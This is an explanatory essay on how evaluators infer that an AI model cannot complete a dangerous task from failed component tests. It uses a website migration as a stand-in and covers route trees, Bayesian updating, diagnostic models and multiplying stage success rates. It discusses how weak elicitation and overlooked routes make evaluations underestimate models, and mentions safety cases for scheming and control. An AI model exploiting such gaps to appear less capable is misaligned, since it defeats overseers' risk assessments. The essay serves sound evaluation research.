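# What failed subtasks show about an AI model's ability to carry out a whole dangerous task

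## What do component-skill tests measure, and why not test the whole task?

Before releasing a new AI model, developers usually run dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model could help someone do serious harm or could do it unaided. The main worries are chemical and biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that act for long periods without human direction. Most of these evaluations test parts of a dangerous task, such as what the model knows about chemistry, whether it can plan an experiment, or whether it can find a flaw in a practice computer system. Few test the whole task. When a model does badly on a part that the task seems to require, evaluators often conclude that it could not do the whole task.

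That conclusion is an *inability claim*, the claim that a model cannot do a given task even without safeguards. A filter that blocks a model's answers may protect the public, but it doesn't show whether the model is able to do the task. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish inability from control, where existing safeguards stop the system from doing harm, and from trustworthiness, where the system could do harm but consistently behaves well. Their template is for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and they based it on inability, which they considered the simplest and best understood of these arguments.

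### A website move and its parts

As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, suppose a company wants a model to move its website to a new server, and the model has never seen the site. The model has to get access to the machines, copy the data, configure the new server, repair whatever breaks and check the result. The *end-to-end task* is all of this work, from the starting situation to the final outcome, with nothing done for the model. If an engineer logs in first and leaves the session open, the model has an easier job.

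| Term | Meaning | In the website move |
|---|---|---|
| Component skill | An ability that evaluators think a task draws on, and that they test apart from the task | Knowledge of database commands, tested with multiple-choice questions |
| Subtask | A piece of the task that evaluators set and grade separately | Making a site load after someone else has copied it to a badly configured server |
| Milestone | A checkpoint inside a task that marks how far an attempt has got | All the data has reached the new server |
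| Proxy task | A safer or cheaper task that stands in for the one of real concern | Moving the site of an invented shop with no customers |
| Elicitation | The prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance | Giving the model a command line, the server's manual and time to retry |

A test of a component skill can be very different from the whole task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on WMDP-Chem, a public set of multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. It treats the score as a measure of knowledge and notes that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to misuse chemistry. Similarly, in the website example, a model that can pick the right command from four options may not be able to type it at the right moment on an undocumented server.

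Other tests resemble the actual work more closely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) pairs knowledge questions with tests of experimental design, and its most sensitive tests cover workflows that map directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate proxies for them. In a taxonomy of biological safety tests, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, separates general scientific knowledge and reasoning from the specialised knowledge needed for one particular step of the whole process. Only the specialised knowledge is tied to a particular step, which makes it easier to tell where a model with a low score would be stopped.

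Every score also depends on elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold, meaning the software and tools through which a model acts. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An evaluator who had stopped at the first figure would have concluded that the model lacked the skill, when the low score was mostly due to inadequate tools.

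### Why evaluators rarely run the whole task

The law is one obstacle to testing whole weapons-development tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who publish what they find, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. They therefore often use what the report calls benign proxy tasks, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. A fully faithful test of a harmful task would also cause the harm if the model succeeded. The website move has a mild version of this problem, since few companies would let an untested agent work on a shop that is taking orders.

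*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends proxy tasks for ethical reasons but warns that performance on them does not always predict what happens in real decisions, especially when people and AI systems work together. It proposes that researchers measure how similar two tasks are, and apply results from one to the other only after showing that the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. It gives an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example threshold. A proxy could meet that threshold while leaving unexplained almost three quarters of the variation in results that weren't used to fit the prediction.

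Testing the whole task is also demanding. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations, the closest thing to a whole-task test. In a biological simulation, some novices carry out a safe imitation of a core sequence of steps with the model's help, others do so without it, and evaluators compare the two groups' success rates. Automated benchmarks take days, and tests of selected key abilities take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The Forum considers threat simulations so demanding that developers may not be able to run one for every model, and suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from models in general.

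Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, add that realistic tasks are hard to build, especially when they involve other people or large systems, or take a long time. Even a simulation leaves out parts of the end-to-end task. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the organisers of a rigorous study supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear statement of the goal, all of which real attackers would have to provide for themselves.

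Even if a test of the whole task is legal, safe and affordable, success may be too rare to observe. If a model completes the website move once in every thousand attempts, an evaluator who runs 50 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of seeing no success, because 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. A model that could not do the task at all would also show no successes. At 95% confidence, 50 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 6%. Yet if users of the deployed model made 5,000 such attempts, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99%.

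*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the general problem in a much simpler case, the chance that a model produces a particular next word or word fragment. When that probability is far below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no instances, so the evaluator cannot tell a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller.

One way round this is to split the task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, credited to Phuong and colleagues, in which evaluators divide the task into ordered milestones and run the model a few times from a prepared state at the start of each. Evaluators can then see what a model does at the fourth stage even if it would almost never get there unaided. The paper calls the result a clean sheet if every run fails. A clean sheet is evidence about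 single attempts from prepared states, whereas the risk after release depends on many attempts that start from scratch.

Testing smaller pieces of a task can also give earlier warning. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to break hard challenges into component skills and score incremental progress, so they can see ability growing before any model completes the whole task.

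### The inference from a failed part

Testing component skills would be of limited use for safety decisions if the results couldn't support conclusions about the whole task. The basic inference is that if the task requires a skill the model lacks, the model cannot do the task. For example, if moving the website requires copying its database, a model that cannot copy a database cannot move the website, however well it configures servers.

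T stands for "the model can complete the whole task" and S for "the model has the skill". The symbol → means "only if", and ¬ means "not".

- T → S (the model can do the task only if it has the skill)
- ¬S (the model lacks the skill)
- Therefore ¬T (the model cannot do the task)

Logicians call this form of argument *modus tollens*. It is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be too. If the task requires several skills, S₁ to Sₙ, showing that the model lacks one of them is enough to conclude that it can't do the task, so the evaluator need not test the rest.

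The Frontier Model Forum describes the industry's version, called "bottleneck assessment". Domain experts identify which missing abilities now prevent would-be attackers from causing severe harm, and evaluators test whether the model would supply them. If the model lacks at least one, the developer can argue that the risk is low even before adding safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) applies the same reasoning more formally. Testers list the strategies by which an AI system might cause an unacceptable outcome. They then design proxy tasks that any system capable of those strategies should be able to do, and check that the system fails them even after training aimed at those tasks.

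Neither premise comes directly from a test. The first is a judgement about the task that evaluators often leave unstated. Balesni and colleagues reconstruct most dangerous-capability evaluations as four steps: draw a graph of the relevant capabilities and how they depend on one another, write tasks that measure them, run the tasks and turn each result into a probability, and combine the probabilities. They add that evaluators usually do not define the graph explicitly or assign the probabilities, so an outsider who doubts that a skill is necessary may find no written claim to dispute.

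The second premise is that the model lacks the skill, but the test shows only that the model failed. Although a success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failure sets no upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluators drew out the model's best performance. They also suggest that a model might learn a missing component skill during the task from the material in front of it. They dispute the evidence for the premise rather than the logic of the inference. If they are right, ¬S is at best probable, and the case for it is only as strong as the effort made to get the model to succeed.

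Passing a component test does not prove that a model can do the whole task, because nothing about T follows from T → S and S. A model that copies databases perfectly may still lock itself out of the new server. Even a model with every skill on the list may fail, since the premise is only that the task requires those skills, not that they are enough.

Developers do read high scores with this caution. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a version of its Mythos 5.1 model, when tested on running influence campaigns, had scored within the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated rather than human. That is a fair reason to doubt that a high score shows real-world ability, and low scores should be read with the same care. A low score against simulated people supports the claim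 that a model can't manipulate real people only if success with real people requires whatever the simulation tests.

### Low scores as grounds for release

Developers have relied on this inference for years, often without stating it. Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from around the start of 2025, cites Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as observing that laboratories implicitly rely on low benchmark scores as evidence that their models are safe. The reasoning, which the article calls the "safety-through-incompetence" argument, is that a model that cannot score well on a biology quiz presumably could not help to create a bioweapon. Goemans and colleagues likewise wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on implicit or explicit inability arguments for the systems of the time.

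The argument from the biology quiz persuaded people because a model that knows almost no biology is a poor adviser on biology. Its conclusion was probably right for the weak models of 2023. But those models did badly on nearly all of the quiz's questions, so nobody had to establish which ones the dangerous task depended on, and the argument left that open.

That margin has shrunk. Transformer noted that LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tests, was released in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which a later OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also says that in 2025 several major developers released models with additional safeguards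 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had anticipated that early arguments for safety would rest on models' inability and later ones on something else.

Developers still claim that their models lack dangerous abilities, but they now have fewer failures to support those claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were by then saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. The company based its judgement primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff. An evaluator can misjudge one skill and still reach the right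 verdict if a model fails almost every test, but if it passes most of them, the verdict depends on the few failures, and a mistake about one of those can make the verdict wrong.

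## When does failing one skill show that a model cannot do the whole task?

When a claim that a model cannot do a task rests on one or two failed tests, it matters whether the model could have finished the task another way. An engineer who can't write a script to copy a website's data may still move the site with a ready-made migration tool. A *route* is a set of steps sufficient to complete the task, and a *necessary skill* is one that every available route requires. A model that lacks a necessary skill cannot do the task, but lacking any other skill rules out only the routes that require it.

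### Drawing the routes

An AND/OR tree shows all the routes to a goal in one diagram. Security specialists use a version called an attack tree, which has the attacker's goal at the root, subgoals branching off below it, and single actions at the leaves (Mantel and Probst, 2019). The attacker has to complete every branch joined by an AND, but only one of the branches joined by an OR.

Suppose there are two ways to move the company's website:

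- Move the website: route 1 OR route 2
  - Route 1: access to the machines AND a copying script AND server configuration
  - Route 2: access to the machines AND a ready-made migration tool

On route 1, the model logs in, writes a script to copy the data, and sets up the new server. On route 2, the tool copies the data and sets up the server, so the model only has to log in and run the tool.

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier attaches values to the nodes, such as the cost of an action or whether it needs special equipment. An analyst can then find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, or the best attack for someone with little skill. Mantel and Probst note that the same method shows which attacks are open to an attacker with given skills. An evaluator can apply it to a model by marking each leaf as possible if the model has the skill and impossible if it doesn't, and then working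 upwards. An AND node is possible if all the nodes directly below it are possible, and an OR node is possible if at least one of them is.

### Every route has to be blocked

The rule for inferring inability follows from the tree. Let R₁ to Rₘ stand for the routes, each written as the set of skills it requires, and let K stand for the set of skills the model has. If the list of routes is complete, the model can do the task (T) only if K contains every skill on at least one route:

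T → (R₁ ⊆ K) or (R₂ ⊆ K) or … or (Rₘ ⊆ K)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". By *modus tollens*, we can conclude ¬T, that the model cannot do the task, only if every item on the right is false, meaning that the model lacks at least one skill on every route. The missing skill can differ between routes. The simpler inference from T → S works when every route includes S.

| Skills the model lacks | Route 1 | Route 2 | Does inability follow? |
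|---|---|---|---|
| Copying script | Blocked | Open | No |
| Copying script and server configuration | Blocked | Open | No |
| Access | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| Copying script and migration tool | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |

The number of failed tests is a poor guide to whether a model can do the whole task. A model may still move the site after failing both scripting and configuration, but it can't move it without access, even if it passes every other test.

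The argument holds only if the evaluator has considered every route to completing the task. Suppose the hosting company also sells an automatic transfer, which customers order through a web form without logging in to either machine. Access to the machines is then unnecessary, so a model that failed the access test might still move the site. Overlooking a route can only lead the evaluator to underestimate the model.

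Engineers use the same logic to study breakdowns. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis*, Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. A fault tree has the failure of the whole system at the top and component failures at the bottom, connected by gates. The output of an AND gate fails only if all its inputs fail, while that of an OR gate fails if any input does. In their example, a partly redundant computer keeps running if one of its two processors fails, but stops if their shared power supply fails.

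Two of their terms carry over to skills. A minimal path set is a set of components that keeps the system running, with none to spare, and corresponds to a route. A minimal cut set is a set of components whose joint failure stops the system, again with none to spare. It corresponds to a combination of missing skills that rules out the task. Their formula for the top of the tree is that the system fails when every minimal path set contains at least one failed component. Applied to the website, it gives:

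The model cannot move the site if (no access OR no script OR no configuration) AND (no access OR no tool)

Multiplying this out gives three minimal cut sets: no access; both no script and no tool; both no configuration and no tool. An evaluator can then choose the set that is easiest to test well.

An evaluator can rule out a huge number of routes without testing each one. If a task has ten stages and three ways to get through each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, but the evaluator can rule them all out by showing that the model fails all three ways at a single stage. The industry's bottleneck assessments work best in this situation, which requires a stage that no route skips and a complete list of the ways through it.

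Routes that look separate sometimes share a requirement that nobody has included in the diagram. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. Similarly, the script and the migration tool might both require a model to understand the server's error messages. A model without that skill could use neither route, so testing for it would be more useful than testing scripting. A shared cause can also mislead, since a test machine with no network connection would make the model fail both the script test and the tool test regardless of its skill.

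### Grounds for calling a skill necessary

Some reasons for thinking a skill is necessary are much stronger than others. The strongest is that the goal requires it by definition. For example, a company has not moved its website until the site's data are on the new server, and no new tool can change that.

More often, a skill is necessary only because of the tools available today. If nobody has written a migration tool for the company's unusual database, someone has to write a script to copy the data. That stops being true once such a tool appears, so a claim that the skill is necessary should include a date and a list of the tools the model could use.

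The weakest reason to think a task requires a skill is that people usually use that skill to do it. If experienced engineers all say they write a script, that is good evidence of how engineers work. But they may never have needed to look for an alternative, and a model may be good at things they are not. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI systems learn from different material and in different ways from people, and so may have a very different pattern of abilities. They argue that this makes it hard to list all the threats a system might pose. An expert asked what holds novices back will naturally think of human novices, so evaluators who treat the answer as a fact about the task may test a model for a skill it could do without.

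Research on automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, has a precise version of the idea of a necessary step. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a planning task by the available actions, the starting state and the goals. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every sequence of actions that reaches the goals. A new tool adds actions, which leaves all the old plans in place and may create new ones, so a fact can stop being a landmark but can't become one. For the same reason, a correct judgement that a skill is necessary may become wrong as tools improve, even if the model doesn't change.

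Hoffmann and colleagues also note that if no plan reaches the goals, every fact counts as a landmark under the definition, because there is no plan to serve as a counterexample. Evaluators could create a similar problem by giving the model too few tools for anyone to finish the task, since any skill would then look necessary.

Landmarks are facts about the world, but evaluators can easily confuse them with skills. In the website move, "the data are on the new server" is a landmark, but "the model has written a copying script" is not, because the tool would also put the data there. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) uses the term disjunctive landmark for a set of facts of which at least one must be true at some point. "A script has copied the data" and "a tool has copied the data" form such a set. An evaluator who tests only scripting because the data must reach the new server has mistaken one way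 of getting the data there for the only way.

Checking necessity is hard even in this simplified setting. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. Their own program uses approximations. The result concerns the worst case, and a person can check a case with only two routes by hand. But an evaluator of a real task lacks the full list of possible actions that a planning program starts with.

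Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators assessing misuse would have to be better than attackers at finding routes to harm. They think this is possible against amateurs but doubtful against states, and they consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes.

### The missing branches of a fault tree

An experiment suggests that if experts added a margin for routes they had not thought of, the margin would be too small. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use a diagram of the reasons why a car fails to start. Their 1980 chapter gives the instructions and the main figures.

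One group of 93 people saw a tree with six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a branch called "all other problems". Two smaller groups of college students saw versions of the tree that left out three of the named causes. The instructions told everyone that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

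People moved only a small part of the missing branches' share to "all other problems", whereas allowing for those branches would have meant moving all of it.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had fully allowed for the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
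| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree (13 other mechanics, in the mechanics' case), not from records of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that the diagram affected people's answers, but it doesn't measure how accurate those answers were. In a second study, a tree with missing branches reduced people's estimates of how likely starting failures were overall, as well as the share they gave to unnamed causes.

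The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. However, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with about 16% for the students who saw the same tree, although both groups were small. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

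The cause is less settled. The obvious explanation is that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a missing branch doesn't come to mind easily. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others, the ambiguity of the branches and the credibility of the cover story.

The people in these experiments were judging causes of failure rather than an AI model's routes to success, but an evaluator's task is similar. An evaluator with a diagram of known routes has to decide how much weight to give unknown ones, and may well give them too little even after admitting that the diagram is incomplete.

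### A failed test as evidence

An evaluator who cannot be sure that a skill is necessary can still learn something from a failure. Bayes' rule shows how much. It combines the probability that the model is capable before the test, called the prior, with the chance of failure for capable and incapable models:

P(capable given failure) = P(capable) × P(failure if capable) ÷ P(failure)

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can move the website. Suppose also that a model that can't move it has a 70% chance of failing the scripting test. Such a model might pass because it can write scripts but lacks another skill the move requires. A model that can move the website has a 10% chance of failing the test, perhaps because of a poor prompt or bad luck.

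In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models that the evaluator knows equally little about, 200 are capable and 800 are not. Of the capable models, 20 fail the test, and of the incapable ones, 560 fail. A model that fails therefore has a 20 ÷ 580 chance of being capable, or about 3.4%, which looks reassuring.

Now suppose that 30% of the capable models cannot write scripts at all and would use the migration tool. All 60 of them fail the scripting test, as do 14 of the other 140, so 74 capable models fail instead of 20. The probability that a failed model is capable is 74 ÷ 634, or about 11.7%. A failure still lowers the evaluator's estimate, but by much less.

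If two thirds of the capable models would use the tool, capable and incapable models would fail the scripting test equally often, and a failure would leave the estimate at 20%. If more than two thirds would use it, a failure would be slight evidence that the model *could* move the website.

The 30% is the kind of number that people underestimated in the car experiment. The students in the first row of the table gave "all other problems" about three tenths of its correct share. An evaluator who made the same error would estimate about 9% instead of 30%, and so calculate a probability of about 6% instead of 11.7%.

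The conclusion also depends on the prior, which should rise as models improve. If a model has passed most of its other tests, an evaluator might reasonably start with a 50% probability that it can do the whole task. A failure then lowers that probability to 12.5% if every capable model needs to write scripts, but only to about 35% if 30% of capable models would use the tool instead.

Repeating the scripting test solves only part of the problem. Suppose that the 560 incapable models fail every time because they can't write scripts, and that the 14 capable models failed by chance. With more attempts, the 14 would soon pass. The 60 models that rely on the tool would keep failing, so the probability that a failing model can do the whole task could never drop below 60 ÷ 620, or about 9.7%. Better prompts and more attempts can show whether a model lacks the skill, but not whether it needs the skill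 for the task. Testing whether models can use the migration tool would help more, since most of those 60 would pass.

### What educational testing assumes about missing skills

These calculations assume that a model either needs a skill or doesn't. But lacking a skill can also make success less likely without ruling it out. Researchers in educational testing have developed cognitive diagnosis models for this, which are statistical models that relate a person's skills to their chance of answering a question correctly. The formulas below include only the skills that the question draws on, and αₖ is 1 if the person has skill k and 0 if not.

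The strictest is the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts* (2021) sets it out in two parts:

η = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ

P(correct) = 1 − s if η = 1, and g if η = 0

The product η equals 1 only if the person has all the skills. The slip rate s is the chance that such a person still gets the answer wrong, and the guessing rate g is the chance that someone who lacks at least one skill gets it right. The model is conjunctive, meaning that missing one skill lowers the chance of success as much as missing all of them. It comes closest to the reasoning behind a bottleneck assessment, except that a missing skill reduces the chance of success to g rather than zero. *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) compares it with an "or" version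 called DINO, in which any one skill is enough.

In a compensatory model, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. A simple form adds a separate contribution for each skill:

P(correct) = β₀ + β₁α₁ + β₂α₂ + … + βₙαₙ

Here β₀ is the chance of success with none of the skills, and each other β term is the amount one skill adds. Missing skill k lowers the chance of success by exactly βₖ, so a failed component test shows that the model is less likely to succeed, but not that it can't.

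The G-DINA model covers both possibilities. As *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) explains, it adds up the effects of individual skills and of their interactions. For two skills this gives:

P(correct) = β₀ + β₁α₁ + β₂α₂ + β₁₂α₁α₂

If β₁ and β₂ are zero, neither skill helps without the other, and the formula reduces to DINA. If β₁₂ is zero, the effects of the two skills add up. Researchers can therefore estimate from the data how far one skill makes up for another. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), which studies a widely used mechanics test, chose G-DINA because earlier work on the test had used DINA, and it considered DINA's assumption that no skill can make up for another too restrictive. If that assumption is doubtful for physics test questions, it needs some defence for a task that takes hours and allows many ways of recovering from mistakes.

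A multiple-strategy model allows for different routes. It calculates a separate η for each strategy, from the skills that the strategy requires, and takes the largest:

η = max(η₁, η₂, …, ηₘ)

P(correct) = 1 − s if η = 1, and g if η = 0

This is the AND/OR tree with slips and guesses added. A missing skill makes no difference if the person has every skill that another strategy requires.

The choice of statistical model can completely change the conclusion. Suppose an AI model has access, can configure a server and can run the migration tool, but can't write a copying script. Let s be 10% and g be 5%. In the compensatory version, let β₀ be 5%, and let access add 35 percentage points and scripting and configuration add 25 each. An AI model with all three skills then has a 90% chance of success, as in the other versions.

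| Assumption | Chance of moving the website without scripting |
|---|---|
| Conjunctive, with route 1 as the only route | 5% |
| Compensatory, with the skills of route 1 | 65% |
| Multiple strategies, with routes 1 and 2 | 90% |

All three rows start from the same failed test. The conjunctive assumption seems most plausible for a broad requirement such as access, without which the model couldn't use its other skills. It is less plausible for a narrow requirement such as knowing the right command, since a model good at reading error messages could try a command, see it fail and correct it.

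In education, researchers can check such assumptions against data because they have many examinees' answers to the questions themselves. To check them for the website move, an evaluator would need results from many models attempting the whole move, including some that can write scripts and some that can't. Evaluators rarely have such results for a dangerous task.

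## Can success rates on the parts be multiplied into a rate for the whole?

Evaluators who can't run a whole dangerous task can still measure how often a model completes each part. Suppose a model copies a website's data correctly in half of its attempts, and configures the new server correctly in half of its attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance that the model does both. That figure is correct if the second rate comes from attempts in which the model had already copied the data itself, but it may be badly wrong if the two rates come from separate tests.

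### The chain rule

Let M₁ to Mₙ be the milestones of a task, where Mₙ is the finished job, and suppose that the model can finish only by passing all of them in order. P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that it passes the second milestone given that it has passed the first:

P(M₂ | M₁) = P(M₁ and M₂) ÷ P(M₁)

Rearranging gives P(M₁ and M₂) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁). Repeating this for each later milestone gives the chain rule, where P(T) is now the chance that a single attempt completes the task:

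P(T) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂) × … × P(Mₙ | M₁ and … and Mₙ₋₁)

Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the exact rate for the whole task, even when success at one stage affects the chance of success at the next, provided each stage's rate is calculated only from attempts that succeeded at every earlier stage. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates this with a pack of cards. The first card is an ace one time in 13. If it is, only three aces remain among 51 cards, so the second card is an ace one time in 17, and the chance of two aces is 1/13 × 1/17 = 1/221. Multiplying 1/13 by itself would give 1/169, which is the chance of drawing an ace from each of two full packs.

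Testing a component skill separately leaves out the effects of earlier steps. A test of server configuration, for example, typically starts with the data already copied neatly onto the server. In the whole job, the model has to work from its own copy, perhaps with files in odd places and much of its time already used. Its success rate at configuration once it has copied the data could therefore be lower than its rate in the separate test. It could also be higher, because the model may have learned how the site is laid out while copying the data.

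### What two separate rates leave open

Suppose the model would succeed at copying in 50 of 100 attempts and at configuration in 50 of the same 100. The number of attempts in which it would do both depends on how the successes overlap.

| How the successes overlap | Attempts that succeed at both |
|---|---|
| The model configures correctly only in the attempts where it copies badly | 0 |
| Copying well makes no difference to configuration | 25 |
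| The same 50 attempts succeed at both | 50 |

Multiplying the two rates gives the right result only in the middle row. A tight time limit could push the result towards zero, if copying the data carefully enough to succeed leaves no time to configure the server. Differences between websites could push it towards 50, because a simple site is easy both to copy and to configure. The average of the two rates is 50% in every row, so the average share of steps completed can't be used as the chance of completing the whole task.

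In general, if the separate rates are p and q, the rate for both lies within these limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper limit on the success rate is the useful one for arguing that a model can't do the whole task. If a model passes one necessary stage 2% of the time, it can't complete the task more than 2% of the time, however good it is at the rest. This assumes the model would do no better at that stage during the whole task than it did in the separate test.

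*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies two separately measured rates. Its benchmark tests whether an AI agent uses the narrowest permissions a request needs. In the first test, the agent chooses from a library of "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds of work. In the second, the agent receives the correct instructions and chooses the tools. The two tests use different requests, 600 for the first and 1,543 for the second. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.7, made exactly the right choice 54.8% of the time in the first test and 26.1% in the second, which gives a product of 14.3%.

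The two success rates alone are consistent with any combined rate from 0 to 26.1%, so their product isn't necessarily an upper bound. Li and colleagues call it an "optimistic upper bound" because it assumes independence and ignores the later effects of choosing the wrong instructions. But those effects can't lower the combined rate, because the product already counts every wrong choice as a failure of the whole. To find the combined rate, we would need to know how well the model chooses tools after choosing the right instructions, which neither test measured.

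There is some reason to think the combined rate is higher than the product. In both tests, the models did far better on plainly worded requests than on ambiguous ones. If a request that is plain at the first stage tends to be plain at the second, successes will fall on the same requests. Suppose that half of all requests are plain and a model gets them right 90% of the time at each stage, while it gets the other half right 10% of the time. Its average is 50% at each stage and the product is 25%, but it gets both stages right on 41% of requests:

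½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41

The mistake matters little for Li and colleagues' main point that models often take broader permissions than they need. A model that does so fails the benchmark, though it may well complete the user's request. The same mistake would be serious in a claim that a model can't do a task, because that claim depends on a true upper bound.

### Retries

Even when the conditional rates are right, multiplying them may give the success rate only for a model that gets one try at each stage. The website move has five stages, from getting access to checking the result. If the model has an 80% chance of passing each stage after passing the earlier ones, its chance of finishing is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

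If the model can retry each stage once, and the second try is independent of the first, it fails a stage only when both tries fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Its chance of passing each stage rises from 80% to 96%. Its chance of finishing all five stages rises from 0.8⁵, or about 33%, to 0.96⁵, or about 82%, even though the model is no more skilled than before.

A retry helps only if the model notices that it has failed, can undo the damage, and has a real chance of succeeding the second time. If the model fails to copy the data because it doesn't understand the database's format, it will probably fail again for the same reason. If all its failures are like that, its chance of finishing stays at 33% even with retries.

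### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves on average and would have practically no chance of a perfect solution.

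Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got a system based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to complete all the moves perfectly. The system asks the model for one move at a time, and shows it only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, then:

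P(the right answer wins) = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When p is 99.9% and k is 3, the wrong answer wins on about one move in a billion, so the chance of getting every move right is about 99.9%. Voting stops errors from compounding because the system corrects most of them before the next move depends on them. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four gives about 99%.

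These figures assume errors are independent, but some moves were unusually hard for the model, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also had the system discard answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model had become confused. This reduced the number of moves on which the model repeatedly went wrong.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. With just one wrong alternative, p has to exceed 50%. Below that, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, so voting can't fix the results of a model that usually fails a component test. Retrying can still help if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct result. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent tries has about an 88% chance of at least one success in 20.

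The researchers gave the model a complete strategy for the puzzle and decided in advance what counted as a step, to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. In the website move, nobody could write such a strategy in advance, because the model has never seen the site and doesn't know what will break. A system could hold a vote on each command before running it, but the model might not know which commands were worth considering.

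The experiment refutes the argument that a small error rate at each step must prevent a model from completing a long task, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can organise a long task for itself. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early experiments in which models split up large multiplication problems without a fixed plan. They also acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the puzzle, so a model able to write one wouldn't need to make a million correct moves.

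### Milestones compared with whole tasks

A product of stage rates also leaves out any other way of finishing. Suppose the model could order the hosting company's automatic transfer instead, with an independent 20% chance of success. Adding this route to the original five stages, without retries, raises its chance of moving the website from 33% to 46%:

1 − (1 − 0.33) × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.46

An evaluator who didn't know about the transfer would still report 33%.

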